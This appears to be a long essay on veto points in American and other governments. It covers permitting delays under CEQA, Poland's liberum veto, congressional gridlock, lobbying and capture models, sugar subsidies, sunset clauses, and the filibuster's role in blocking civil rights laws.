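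Klein and Derek Thompson developed the point in *Abundance* (2025), written mainly for fellow liberals. They argue that Democrats subsidize goods like housing and clean energy while defending rules that make them hard to build. Many of the rules date from the 1960s and 1970s, when planners drove highways through city neighbourhoods and factories polluted with little restraint. Klein and Thompson think the rules were a reasonable response to those problems but now protect a polluting status quo by obstructing railways, power lines and apartment blocks.

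One of their examples is California's high-speed rail line between San Francisco and Los Angeles. In 2008 voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds for the line, which the state expected to cost about $33 billion and to open by 2020. The environmental review began in 2012 and was still unfinished in 2024. That year the state put the cost at $89 billion or more and expected the first section, in the Central Valley, to open in the early 2030s. Vetoes explain only part of the delay and added cost. The state never had the money for the whole line, and its auditor reported in 2018 that officials had raised the cost by starting construction before they had bought enough land.

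A housing project in Berkeley is a clearer example. In September 2021 the University of California's governing board approved homes for about 1,100 students and more than 100 formerly homeless people on land the university owned. Two local groups sued under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a 1970 law that requires public bodies to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out or approve. In February 2023 an appeals court ruled that the university should have studied the noise of student parties. Seven months later the legislature changed the law so that noise from residents no longer counts as an environmental effect. In June 2024 the state's supreme court let the project proceed, after lawsuits and protests had delayed it for nearly three years.

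Fukuyama's 2016 essay suggests that the Berkeley case is not an isolated one. Almost anyone can sue under CEQA, and established environmental organizations file only 13% of the suits. Business competitors, unions and neighbours file most of the rest, and half of all suits target public projects. Few suits kill a project outright, but many banks will not finance one while a suit is pending, so a plaintiff can succeed through delay even if the suit eventually fails.

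Opponents challenge only about 1% of federal decisions in court, and most of the delay comes from agencies trying to make their paperwork hold up there. One review, of a plan to raise the Bayonne Bridge near New York City, lasted five years and filled 10,000 pages. Congress responded in 2023 by setting page limits and a two-year deadline for the longest type of review.

Countries with fewer veto points also have trouble building. Fukuyama mentions Berlin's airport, which opened years late, and the long British argument over a third runway at Heathrow. He still prefers the German procedure, which keeps a check on projects but applies it only once. One authority reviews a project in about six months, the public takes part early, and opponents have a month to sue.

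Astral Codex Ten suggests that such vetoes accumulate because officials, like the FDA's reviewers, get more blame for harm they allow than for good they prevent. Anyone who removes a safeguard can expect to be punished when something goes wrong. But the process can reverse, as it did in June 2025, when California exempted most new housing within cities from CEQA after years of complaints about rents.

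### One deputy against a parliament

The extreme case of a veto comes from the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state with an elected king and a parliament of nobles called the Sejm. By custom, the more than 150 deputies in its lower chamber decided unanimously. For a long time, the majority pressed objectors until they gave way. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let the session run beyond its normal length and left, and the chamber accepted that his objection had ended it. From then on any deputy could end a session by objecting, a power known as the liberum veto, or "free veto". Because the Sejm treated a session's laws as one package, a single objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed.

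The Polish nobles saw kings elsewhere in Europe pushing parliaments aside, and they regarded the veto as their guarantee against tyranny, since a king could not do the same to them by buying a majority. But the veto also meant that parliament often could not legislate. About a third of the roughly 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws. Under Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years until 1763, only one passed any.

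In Poland a foreign power of the kind Hamilton feared needed to bribe only one deputy. Russia, Prussia and France all paid deputies to break up sessions. Russia and Prussia also agreed by treaty to preserve the Polish constitution, because a neighbour that could not vote new taxes could not raise a large army. The Commonwealth's army had about 24,000 men on paper, while Prussia, which had a fraction of the population, had about 80,000 in 1740. In 1767 the Russian ambassador sent soldiers to seize and deport leading opponents, and the Sejm then declared the veto a permanent part of the constitution, with Russia as guarantor.

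Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of Poland-Lithuania in 1772. Reformers abolished the liberum veto in the Constitution of 3 May 1791, which they passed in a special form of Sejm that could decide by majority. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided what was left.

The veto was not the only cause of Poland's collapse. Ruinous wars had already weakened the country, and great landowners used deputies as proxies in their feuds. A rule that lets one member in 150 cancel a whole session is also much more extreme than one that lets 41 senators in 100 block a bill. The Polish case is better evidence for Hamilton's warning about small minorities than for Fukuyama's account of Congress. It does count against the idea that a government unable to act is at least safe, because its neighbours may still act against it.

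### How much Congress still does

The most direct reply to the critics is that Congress is less paralysed than they suppose. Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, traced 312 priorities that the majority parties in Congress announced between 1985 and 2024. Congress passed a law on 152 of them, just under half. The majority got its way without significant support from the minority party in only 14% of these successes. In more than half of them, it began with a partisan proposal and backed down.

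Congress now passes fewer laws than in the mid-twentieth century, but they are much longer, and the Congresses of 2019–2020 and 2021–2022 enacted record amounts of legislation. Curry and Lee also show how quickly the parties can agree when both want something. In March 2020 Senate Republicans proposed $1 trillion in pandemic relief, Democrats added their own demands, and Congress passed a $2.2 trillion law within days. Buchanan and Tullock's farmers reached their bargains similarly, by adding everyone's road to the list.

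These figures show that Congress does act, but they are weaker evidence that it acts on what matters. Most bills need some minority support to pass the Senate, so most laws will have that support whether or not the system works well. Long laws can also leave large problems unaddressed, and similarly, most of the extra laws that Tsebelis counted in Western Europe were minor. Curry and Lee themselves concede that stalemate prevails on important issues.

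In *Polarized We Govern?*, Sarah Binder (2014) tried to measure legislative stalemate by identifying the issues that *New York Times* editorials urged Washington to address and checking whether Congress had acted on them. She found that stalemate had become more common since the late 1940s, at times affecting about three-quarters of the most prominent issues. Her measure depends on one newspaper's judgement of what needed doing, and a defender of veto points might think Congress was right to ignore some of its advice.

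Chafetz (2013), in *The Phenomenology of Gridlock*, argues that gridlock is only the absence of legislation, which needs no explanation until someone shows that the public agreed on a particular law strongly enough to meet the Constitution's requirements. House Republicans refused for two years to accept any tax increase. Voters re-elected President Obama in November 2012 after a campaign about taxes, and on January 1, 2013, the House passed an increase for high earners by 257 votes to 167. The veto points were the same as before, but there was new evidence of what voters wanted. His argument works less well for drift, where a law's effect changes whether or not the public has agreed to anything.

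### A weak Congress or too many checks

Some defenders of veto points accept that Congress performs badly but blame Congress itself rather than the constitutional checks. In *Why Congress* (2023), Philip Wallach argues that members have handed their work to party leaders and presidents and have forgotten how to deliberate. Levin makes a similar argument. Both can point out that the same Constitution produced the civil rights and environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, so the number of checks cannot by itself explain why Congress later performed worse. Fukuyama would agree, since he blames the combination of checks and polarization. The two sides disagree about which of these to change. Wallach and Levin want stronger committees and more open debate, while critics doubt that members who gain from conflict will choose to bargain.

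The economist Tyler Cowen questions the diagnosis. In The UnPopulist's *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?*, a conversation with Fukuyama in January 2026, he said that most state governments work far better than they did 40 or 50 years ago, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that helped to produce Covid vaccines within a year. Fukuyama replied that recent successes came from going around the rules. When a fire brought down part of the I-95 highway in Philadelphia in 2023, officials told Governor Josh Shapiro that permits would take six months to a year, and he suspended the rules and reopened the road in under two weeks. Cowen thinks a government that can do this when it matters is in decent shape, but Fukuyama thinks a government cannot run on exceptions. The highway is good evidence that the ordinary permits were slow, though rebuilding an existing road needed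 less review than building a new one.

### Which vetoes the critics would remove

Many critics of veto points accept the ones Madison defended, so the disagreement is narrower than the word "vetocracy" suggests. Chafetz accepts the vetoes held by the two chambers and the president but objects to the filibuster, which the Constitution does not require, and he cites broad public support for efforts to get around it. In *Why American Governments Can’t Get Things Done*, Fukuyama calls for "a culling of the veto points" that courts and Congress have given companies, unions, homeowners and non-profit groups since the 1960s. He wants officials to have more discretion and says they will need new forms of accountability, which he doesn't specify. In his 2013 essay, he warns that giving presidents more power to escape gridlock often creates as many problems as it solves.

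A follower of Madison could accept much of this criticism. Madison wanted elected or appointed bodies with different outlooks to check each other, and a neighbour who sues over student parties represents nobody else. The argument that vetoes prevent errors doesn't support this kind of veto either, because the plaintiff has a stake in the outcome and no duty to judge the project on its merits. Defenders of veto points have more reason to resist criticism of the filibuster, but to do so they have to answer both Hamilton and Madison.

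The two sides disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether Congress neglects more serious problems than it used to, a question on which measures based on page counts and newspaper editorials lead to different conclusions. They also dispute whether veto points cause the neglect or merely reflect divisions among voters. If Chafetz is right about the filibuster, removing it would let through laws that most voters already want, and if Curry and Lee are right, it would mostly produce laws that the next majority repeals, though both effects could occur together.

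The hardest question is how good the blocked proposals would have been, since nobody can observe the effects of a law that never passed. The critics' best evidence comes from comparing states that build with states that do not. For national laws, both sides are mostly guessing about the average quality of the proposals that vetoes stop.

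## Do veto points slow capture or lock it in?

Defenders of veto points say they protect the public from subsidies, tariffs, rules that keep out competitors and other favours to organized groups. A group that wants a new favour has to win at every veto point, but a group that already has a favour can keep it by winning at just one, because a repeal has to pass them all.

### Winning everywhere or winning once

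Suppose a bill has to pass three veto points, and winning at each one takes a group 2 units of resources, whether money, staff time or promises. A new favour worth 5 units to the group is not worth seeking, since it would take 6. But a group that already has the favour would spend 2 units to block its repeal, because it needs to win at only one veto point.

| Number of veto points | Cost of winning a new favour | Cost of blocking its repeal |
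|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |

Each extra veto point makes a favour harder to get but no harder to keep. It also makes repeal harder, since reformers have to win at every stage too.

A favour worth 5 can still exist in a country with three veto points. It may have been worth more when the group won it, or Congress may have passed it as a small part of a bill that nobody dared to block. Keeping it can also be expensive, since blocking reformers who force a fight in three successive Congresses costs 6.

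The number of favours in force depends on how many pass each year and how long each one lasts. Suppose that with few veto points, eight favours pass each year and each lasts four years, so the country has 32 in force from the fourth year on. If more veto points cut the number passed to two a year but let each last 20 years, the total eventually reaches 40. It takes 16 years to reach 32, so the extra veto points reduce the number of favours in force before then and increase it afterwards. Defenders and critics may therefore both find evidence in the same country, defenders in the favours that never passed and critics in the ones that persist.

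The law professor Einer Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, questions the argument that judges should strike down more laws because lobbies have too much influence over legislation. He asks whether the laws already in force are any better than the changes judges would stop. Lobbies influenced the existing laws too, and he concludes that their influence does not justify stricter review.

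### Why a lasting favour fetches a higher price

Veto points can also make interest groups want more favours, because a law is worth more to them if it is hard to repeal. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, treat laws as something legislators sell to interest groups in return for votes, campaign money and promises of future support. The buyer risks losing the benefit, because no court will make a legislature keep its promise. For example, a 1938 law let airlines charge monopoly prices and kept new competitors out. If the next Congress could easily have repealed it, the airlines would have paid only for a few years' profits.

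Rules that make repeal difficult, such as the need to pass two chambers, make a favour to an interest group last longer and so raise its value. They also make the favour harder to get, but Landes and Posner expect the gain in value to be larger, since a modest increase in the cost of passing a law may multiply its life many times. Suppose a favour pays 1 a year. With one veto point, it costs 2 and lasts two years, so the group makes no profit. With three veto points, it costs 6 but lasts ten years, so the group makes a profit of 4.

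Landes and Posner think independent judges add to this durability. Suppose the dairy industry persuades Congress to put a heavy tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine makers offer more to have it removed. Repeal would take too long, but judges who obeyed the current Congress could refuse to enforce the tax. Independent judges would normally enforce it, though they might also strike it down. If the interest rate is 10% and there is a 20% chance in each period that judges will nullify the law, a favour that could last ten periods or more is worth 2.8 to 2.9 times as much as one that lasts a single period. That chance would have to be 45% to 50% to cancel the advantage.

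The argument assumes that judges mostly apply a law as the legislature that passed it intended, and that legislators arrange their institutions to get a good price for the laws they pass. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, object that this ignores collective-action problems among both legislators and judges. A legislator who attacks the courts today gets the whole benefit of a friendlier ruling but shares the resulting fall in the value of future laws with every other legislator.

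The airline law lasted 40 years, and in that time the regulators admitted no new major airline. But Congress dismantled the system in 1978, three years after Landes and Posner wrote. The regulators had already begun to allow cheaper fares and more competition, which left the airlines with less to defend. A favour that depends on an agency can therefore lose much of its value before legislators vote to repeal it.

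### What sets the price of a veto point

The price of 2 for each veto point was an assumption. In Groseclose and Snyder (1996), the price depends on what a rival would pay. *Buying Supermajorities* explains why a lobby might buy more votes than it needs. Suppose five legislators who do not care about an issue decide it by majority vote. A lobby that wants a favour makes them offers, and then an opponent who would spend up to 6 to stop it makes counter-offers.

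If the lobby buys only three votes, the opponent has to win back just one, so the lobby must pay each of its three legislators 6, or 18 in total. If it buys all five, the opponent has to win back three. The lobby then needs to pay each legislator only 2, or 10 in total, because winning back three would cost the opponent 6.

The lobby would have to pay at least 15 if the favour needed four votes out of five, and at least 30 if it needed all five. A higher threshold therefore protects the public, but only in proportion to what the opponent is willing to spend. If the opponent would spend only 1, the three prices fall to about 1.7, 2.5 and 5. If nobody opposes the favour, it costs almost nothing under any of these rules.

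Many new favours have no organized opponent, because each taxpayer or customer loses very little, but a repeal is nearly always opposed by the group that would lose the favour. For that group, blocking a repeal is therefore even easier, compared with winning a favour, than the first table suggests. An industry that profits from the absence of a law, as AI companies may, has the same advantage. Hirsch and Shotts reach a similar conclusion in their model of policy development. When only one group can develop new policies, veto players do the most harm if they let that group protect a status quo that already favours it.

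The result about large majorities depends on the order of the offers, since the losing side always has a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. In the experiments in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019), lobbies bought extra votes as the theory predicts, but the predictions were less accurate when both sides made their offers at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder's *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) corrects one of their own propositions, which holds if the winner does not bribe every member of the coalition.

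Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, extend the idea to several chambers and explain why a chamber might make itself harder to win over. Suppose a lobby has to pay a total of 2 to the second chamber and the president, and 1 to the first chamber. If the first chamber raises its price to 2 by setting up a powerful committee or a supermajority rule, it doubles its income from each bill that passes, while the lobby's total cost rises only from 3 to 4. A legislature with one chamber and no president would double the lobby's total cost by doubling its price, and would drive away many more lobbies, so it does better to let a leader make deals quickly.

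If this is right, adding a veto point to a constitution may lead legislators to create more. The theory assumes that legislators care only about what lobbies pay them. It also fits the Senate better than the House. The House faces the same president and an equally powerful second chamber, but it has no filibuster and gives its leaders a great deal of control.

In a survey of research on bicameralism, the economist Cecilia Testa writes that when legislators also care about policy, a second chamber still makes lobbying more expensive if the two chambers lean the same way, but can make capture easier if they are far apart. She found in a comparison of countries that polarization between the chambers weakened the link between bicameralism and lower corruption. A bill that has to pass more stages is also more likely to run out of time, which weakens legislators when they bargain with lobbies.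 State budgets often pick up projects for well-connected institutions when a government shutdown is close.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the largest study of lobbying outcomes. They took a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the federal government and followed each for four years. According to Endeavors, a research magazine at the University of North Carolina, they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff and studied 20,000 lobbying reports.

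Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When it did change, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Differences in resources, such as money, staff and lobbyists, explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich groups usually faced other rich groups. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of the status quo won six of the seven issues where they had that advantage, and challengers won five of the twelve where they did.

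The president mattered more. The researchers estimated that defenders of the status quo had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

These results support the claim that veto points make Congress hard to buy. *The Case for Gridlock* (2010), by the political scientist Marcus Ethridge, argues that organized groups do better when decisions move from Congress to agencies. But agencies often act when Congress is stuck, so gridlock may send more decisions to them.

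The results do not show that money is harmless. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that four years is a short time and that a group may need a lot of money just to take part. The sample also covers only issues that someone was lobbying on, so it will rarely include a favour so secure that nobody bothers to challenge it.

Opposition seems to matter more than money. In Good Authority, members of the team describe a later paper that compared how business groups did against different opponents on the same issues. Unopposed groups had succeeded 89% of the time after four years. Groseclose and Snyder's model would predict this, and the result suggests that veto points offer little protection against favours that nobody opposes.

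Other researchers have directly compared lobbying for a change with lobbying against one. Amy McKay (2012) used interviews with lobbyists from the 1980s to estimate that it took about three and a half lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, and lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points. Both results fit the cost asymmetry, though neither study separates proposals that served a narrow group from proposals that served the public. Better evidence may come from *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, in which Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues to examine whether the winners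 are still the winners and whether business has gained ground, but the abstract gives no results.

Veto points can also protect a law with few defenders. In 2000 the House voted 420 to 2 to repeal a telephone tax that dated from the Spanish–American War of 1898. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), a paper from the same project, recounts that the groups that wanted repeal had plenty of staff and money. Supporters attached the repeal to a spending bill, which President Clinton vetoed for other reasons. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus was disappearing, and with it the chance of repeal. The tax survived until 2006, when court rulings ended most of it.

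### A tanker lease and a sugar price

In December 2001 a few lines in a defence spending law allowed the US Air Force to lease up to 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing, which was losing airline orders after the September 11 attacks. The Congressional Budget Office found that leasing would cost more than buying. The Air Force needed approval from four congressional committees. Three had approved the lease by the summer of 2003, but the Senate Armed Services Committee refused. Senator John McCain, a member of that committee, used another committee he chaired to obtain Boeing's emails about the deal.

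That autumn the committee accepted a compromise to lease 20 aircraft and buy 80. Boeing then dismissed its finance chief for discussing a job at Boeing with Darleen Druyun while she was negotiating the lease for the Air Force. Druyun later admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate, and she and the finance chief both went to prison. Congress cancelled the lease in 2004. In 2011 Boeing won a competition to supply tankers at a fixed price, and it has since lost more than $7 billion on the contract.

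The case supports the defense of veto points. Three committees approved the deal, and the fourth's delay gave the scandal time to come out. But Senator McCain, who was on the fourth committee, was determined to investigate. Without him, the fourth approval might have been as easy to get as the first three.

Sugar is the usual example on the other side. The US government lends to sugar processors, who may hand over their sugar instead of repaying if the price falls too low. To keep the price up, the government limits imports and how much domestic producers may sell. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the programme costs consumers $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, about $1 billion more than producers gain. The cost is roughly $7 to $10 for each American. Fewer than 5,000 farms grow sugar crops.

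The programme's history fits the lock-in argument less neatly than critics suggest. Sugar quotas began in 1934 under a law that Congress had to renew periodically. In June 1974, when sugar prices were soaring, the House voted 209 to 175 against renewal, and the quotas ended that year. Price support soon returned. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped its opposition to sugar support to win House votes for the president's budget from members from sugar-growing districts. One of them, John Breaux of Louisiana, said his vote was not for sale but "it can be rented".

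Since then, the industry has defended its programme mainly by winning votes. The House rejected amendments to phase out or weaken it by 217 to 208 in 1996, by 221 to 206 in 2013 and by 278 to 137 in 2018. The budget law of July 2025 raised the support price of raw cane sugar from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound. A single chamber voting by simple majority might well have kept the programme too. Veto points helped sugar most in 1981, when the president needed a few more votes and had something to offer the programme's supporters.

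### Making favours expire

An expiry date makes inaction work against the group that benefits from a law, because the group has to win at every veto point again to renew it. In the example with three veto points, renewal costs 6. If the favour pays 1 a year, a five-year renewal is not worth the cost but a ten-year renewal is, so a distant expiry date may not deter anyone.

The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, shows how much an expiry date can change. Boeing's customers have been among its largest beneficiaries. The bank's authority to make new loans expired in mid-2015. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House committee responsible, opposed the bank and did not bring a renewal to a vote. Supporters bypassed him with a petition signed by a majority of the House and won the vote by 313 to 118. The bank was lending again by December, but it could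 not approve deals above $10 million until May 2019, when the Senate confirmed enough board members. Its opponents restricted the bank for nearly four years, though they could not have passed a law to abolish it. It is less clear whether the public gained, since the bank's defenders say that it matches the help other governments give their exporters.

An expiry date helps reformers only if they prefer what happens when the law runs out. Most renewals come to a vote as part of a larger bill. Congress usually renews sugar support in a farm bill, along with programmes for other crops and food aid for poor households, which members from cities want. If the farm bill lapses for long enough, laws from 1938 and 1949 take effect again and require the government to support milk at roughly twice its usual price. Congress has kept these old laws partly to make sure it passes a new farm bill.

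Expiry dates may also give legislators more favours to sell. The law professor Rebecca Kysar (2006) argued that temporary tax breaks let legislators collect from the same lobbies each time a renewal comes up. Landes and Posner expected that a legislature able to sell only short-lived laws would sell fewer. The tax credit for business research supports both arguments to some extent. Congress introduced it in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. Businesses had to lobby for 34 years to keep the credit, and could not count on it when planning long projects.

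From 1976, many American states passed sunset laws, under which agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. These agencies often included the boards that license occupations. Licensing can protect customers, but it also protects people who already have a licence from competition. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Members of the occupation defended their board, and hardly anyone argued against it.

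Expiry dates pose a greater risk to a law that serves the public but has no organized group behind it. The expanded child tax credit expired after a year, while sugar support has survived every farm bill since 1981. Expiry dates therefore work best for subsidies that have organized opponents and that Congress has to vote on separately.

Another remedy is to let a reform take effect unless Congress stops it. From 1977 to 1988 the Pentagon could not close a single major military base, because members of Congress protected the ones in their districts. A 1988 law set up an independent commission to choose which bases to close. Its list would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list, and the president could veto that resolution. Members could no longer save individual bases, and the government closed 97 major ones in four rounds up to 1995. But Congress has to authorize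 each new set of rounds, and it has refused several Pentagon requests since the fifth round in 2005.

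## Do veto points protect minorities or privileges?

Sugar growers are a minority, and the veto points that help them keep their price support could equally help a religious or racial minority stop a law aimed at it. Defenders of veto points usually have persecuted minorities in mind. They claim that the majority cannot exploit a group that can block new laws, because the majority needs that group's consent.

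John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a slaveholder, made the claim long before Buchanan and Tullock did. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851, he argued that every major interest in a country should be able to veto laws that affect it. The South had something close to such a veto while slave and free states had equal numbers of senators. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery in any land taken from Mexico, and both times the ban failed in the Senate. The Senate protected slaveholders, a minority, from being outvoted, but the three million people they enslaved were also a minority and had no veto or vote.

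In the 1990s the law professor Lani Guinier made the argument for people in a much weaker position. Black members of some American local councils lost almost every vote to the same white majority, and she suggested that such bodies might require more than a simple majority to pass a measure.

A veto protects a group only if the group has enough votes to block a bill and wants to keep something it already has. Blocking a bill under the Senate's 60-vote rule takes 41 senators, and no Black American sat in the Senate between 1881 and 1967.

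### Majorities that fall apart

McGann thinks a supermajority rule protects only those minorities who like the status quo or can live with it. A higher threshold makes it harder for a minority that suffers under existing law to change it. Under majority rule, such a minority can bargain its way into a new majority, as the 49 farmers left out of Buchanan and Tullock's road deal could.

He illustrates this with eight voters in three groups, two groups of three and one group of two, who all want different things.

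| Votes needed | Who can change the law | Position of the group of two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | Any two groups | Either larger group may want it as a partner |
| 6 of 8 | The two larger groups | Nobody needs its votes |
| 7 of 8 | All three groups together | It can block any change, and so can the others |

Raising the threshold from five to six strips the smallest group of its influence. Raising it to seven gives the group a veto, which is valuable if existing law treats it well, but either of the other groups can then block changes to laws that treat it badly.

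McGann also offers a general proof that simple majority is the safest voting rule. The proof assumes that people choose the rule without knowing who they will be or what the laws will be, and that they care most about the worst situation in which they could be stuck. A person is stuck when no coalition that includes them has enough votes to change the law. Raising the threshold never frees anyone from such a situation and may create new ones. McGann defends the assumption that people do not know what the status quo will be by pointing to what Hacker calls policy drift. A privacy law written before computers, for example, protects people much less once computers are in use.

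The proof is more about being stuck with a bad outcome than about being harmed. McGann acknowledges that under majority rule, other people can also form a coalition and take away a position that someone was happy with. He expects politicians to treat outsiders fairly because they may need their support later. That expectation is reasonable where coalitions change, as in the Netherlands or Denmark, but it failed in Northern Ireland. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, won every election to its parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972. Catholics faced discrimination in housing and local voting rights, and no part of the majority needed them as partners.

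The 1998 peace agreement therefore gave each community a veto. Thirty of the 108 members of the new assembly could sign a "petition of concern", after which a measure needed substantial support from both unionists and nationalists. Members used the petition 115 times between 2011 and 2016. In November 2015 the assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the Democratic Unionist Party had signed a petition. The veto was meant to keep one community from dominating the other, but in this case it let a party deny a right to gay people in both.

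Guinier and McGann are probably both right about the societies they have in mind. A veto helps a minority whose support the majority never needs, as long as the law already gives that minority something worth defending, but it hurts a minority that can find partners and needs new laws. The United States is a useful test because Black Americans were in the first position for much of their history and later moved to the second.

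### President Johnson's vetoes

After the Civil War, Congress tried to protect the four million people whom the war and the Thirteenth Amendment had freed. In February 1866 it passed a bill to extend the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency that gave freed people food, schools and legal help. President Andrew Johnson vetoed it. The Senate vote to override him was 30 to 18, two votes short of the required two-thirds.

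In March Johnson vetoed the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which made nearly everyone born in the country a citizen with equal rights to make contracts, own property and go to court. He used the minority-protection argument, objecting that eleven of the 36 states had no members in Congress while it passed laws affecting them. This time the Senate overrode him by 33 votes to 15, with one vote to spare, and the House followed. Congress also overrode his vetoes of a new Freedmen's Bureau bill in July and of a March 1867 law that put most of the South under military rule until the states wrote constitutions that let Black men vote.

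These overrides depended on the absence of the southern states. If their 22 senators had been present and voted against the Civil Rights Act, it would have had 33 votes out of 70, less than a majority. So the case also counts against simple majority rule, because freed people had no vote in 1866 and a full Senate would probably not have protected them.

Southern members soon returned to Congress. In 1890 the House voted 155 to 149 for a bill that would have put federal supervisors at congressional elections, mainly to protect Black voters in the South. In the Senate, Democrats talked against it for weeks. In January 1891 a few western Republicans, who cared more about a silver bill, joined them, and the Senate set the elections bill aside by 35 votes to 34. The southern states then wrote new constitutions and laws to keep Black people from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black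 voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

### The filibuster and civil rights

Senators could hold up the elections bill by talking because the Senate had no way to end a debate by vote. It had dropped a motion that could have been used for this when it tidied its rules in 1806, and Binder, who studies the history of the filibuster, thinks it did so by mistake. In 1917 senators adopted cloture, which let two-thirds of those voting end a debate.

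In January 1922 the House passed an anti-lynching bill for the first time, by 231 votes to 119. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Leonidas Dyer, would have made lynching a federal crime, imprisoned officials who failed to protect a prisoner for up to five years, and required the county to pay the victim's family $10,000. Republicans held about 60 of the 96 Senate seats, but southern Democrats filibustered late that year, stopping all other business for about a week, and the Republican leaders dropped the bill without trying for cloture. The Tuskegee Institute counted 57 lynchings in 1922. Congress did not make lynching a specific federal crime until 2022.

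It is hard to say how much of this was due to the filibuster. Some Republican senators thought the Dyer bill unconstitutional, and others may have been glad to avoid a vote. When the Senate debated another anti-lynching bill in 1938, two cloture attempts failed to win even a simple majority. The evidence is clearer for job discrimination. Senators voted 48 to 36 in 1946 and 55 to 33 in 1950 to end debate on a permanent commission for fair employment, but both majorities were too small for cloture. Five times in the 1940s, the House also passed bills against poll taxes, which kept many poor people from voting, but none passed the Senate. Binder and Steven Smith counted 30 measures that filibusters blocked between 1917 and 1994, and half of them concerned civil rights.

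By the 1940s McGann's mechanism had begun to work. Black families had moved in large numbers to northern cities, where both parties wanted their votes, and the parties' northern members could together form majorities for civil rights. The filibuster kept those majorities from passing laws for nearly two decades. It also weakened the laws that did pass. To avoid a filibuster in 1957, senators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over segregated schools and other public facilities.

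The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in hotels and restaurants and discrimination in employment, passed the House in February. Southern senators held it up for about three months. On June 10 the Senate voted 71 to 29 for cloture, four votes more than necessary. This was the first time the Senate had ended a filibuster of a civil rights bill.

Defenders of the filibuster can argue that the struggle to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made the law stronger. Its sponsors needed Republican votes, 27 Republicans supported cloture, and the size of the majority may have helped the South accept the result. Richard Russell of Georgia, who had led the opposition, told his constituents to obey the law. This argument is plausible, but it has to be weighed against the years of legal discrimination before the law passed. A law passed by a smaller majority in 1950 might have met more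 resistance, but it would have given a generation of workers some protection.

### The same rule, for and against the same people

In the early 1970s the Senate began to work on other business while a filibuster continued, so senators no longer had to keep talking. In 1975 it lowered the threshold for most cloture votes to 60. These changes made obstruction easier. Southern senators had largely reserved the filibuster for fighting civil rights bills, but most bills came to routinely need 60 votes to end debate.

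The modern filibuster has sometimes shielded people with little power. On February 15, 2018, a proposal to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers won a 54 to 45 majority in the Senate but failed because it needed 60 votes to advance. A proposal to give about 1.8 million immigrants who had arrived as children a path to citizenship failed the same day by the same vote. The 60-vote rule protected unauthorized immigrants from the first proposal but also denied many of them legal status that a majority of senators supported. Neither proposal was likely to become law anyway. The House did not support the citizenship proposal, and President Trump had threatened to veto it.

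A more recent case shows that people can disagree about which minority needs protection. In March 2025 a bill to keep transgender girls and women out of female school sports won a Senate vote 51 to 45, but fell short of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Opponents of the bill thought the 60-vote rule had protected a small and unpopular group, while supporters thought they were defending a vulnerable group, girls who compete in sports.

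The filibuster has also hindered both parties' efforts to change how Americans vote. In 2022 it stopped a Democratic bill to set national standards for access to voting. In 2026 it stood in the way of the SAVE America Act, a Republican bill to require proof of citizenship and identification. Anyone who thinks one of these bills would have protected voters and the other would have harmed them has a reason to defend the filibuster and a reason to criticize it.

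Because the rule works against majorities of either party, its effect depends on what the status quo contains. Groups that won legal protections by 1975 can use the rule to defend them, but it obstructs people who need new legislation, including low-paid workers whose minimum wage is losing value to inflation.

The 21 smallest states have about 11% of the population and elect 42 senators, enough to block a bill by filibuster, though they are too divided politically to act together. But the same unequal representation can give control of the Senate to a party that won fewer votes nationally, and the senators blocking its bills may then represent more people than the majority does. In that case the filibuster, itself a departure from majority rule, can offset the effect of unequal representation, but nothing in its design ensures this.

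### Evidence from other democracies

Alfred Stepan and Juan Linz (2011), in *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy in the United States*, counted the veto players that elections produce in 23 long-established rich democracies. More than half had one. Australia and Switzerland had three, and only the United States had four, by a broader count than Tsebelis's. The United States also had the most unequal incomes. Stepan and Linz argue that each additional veto player makes it harder to pass laws that would reduce inequality.

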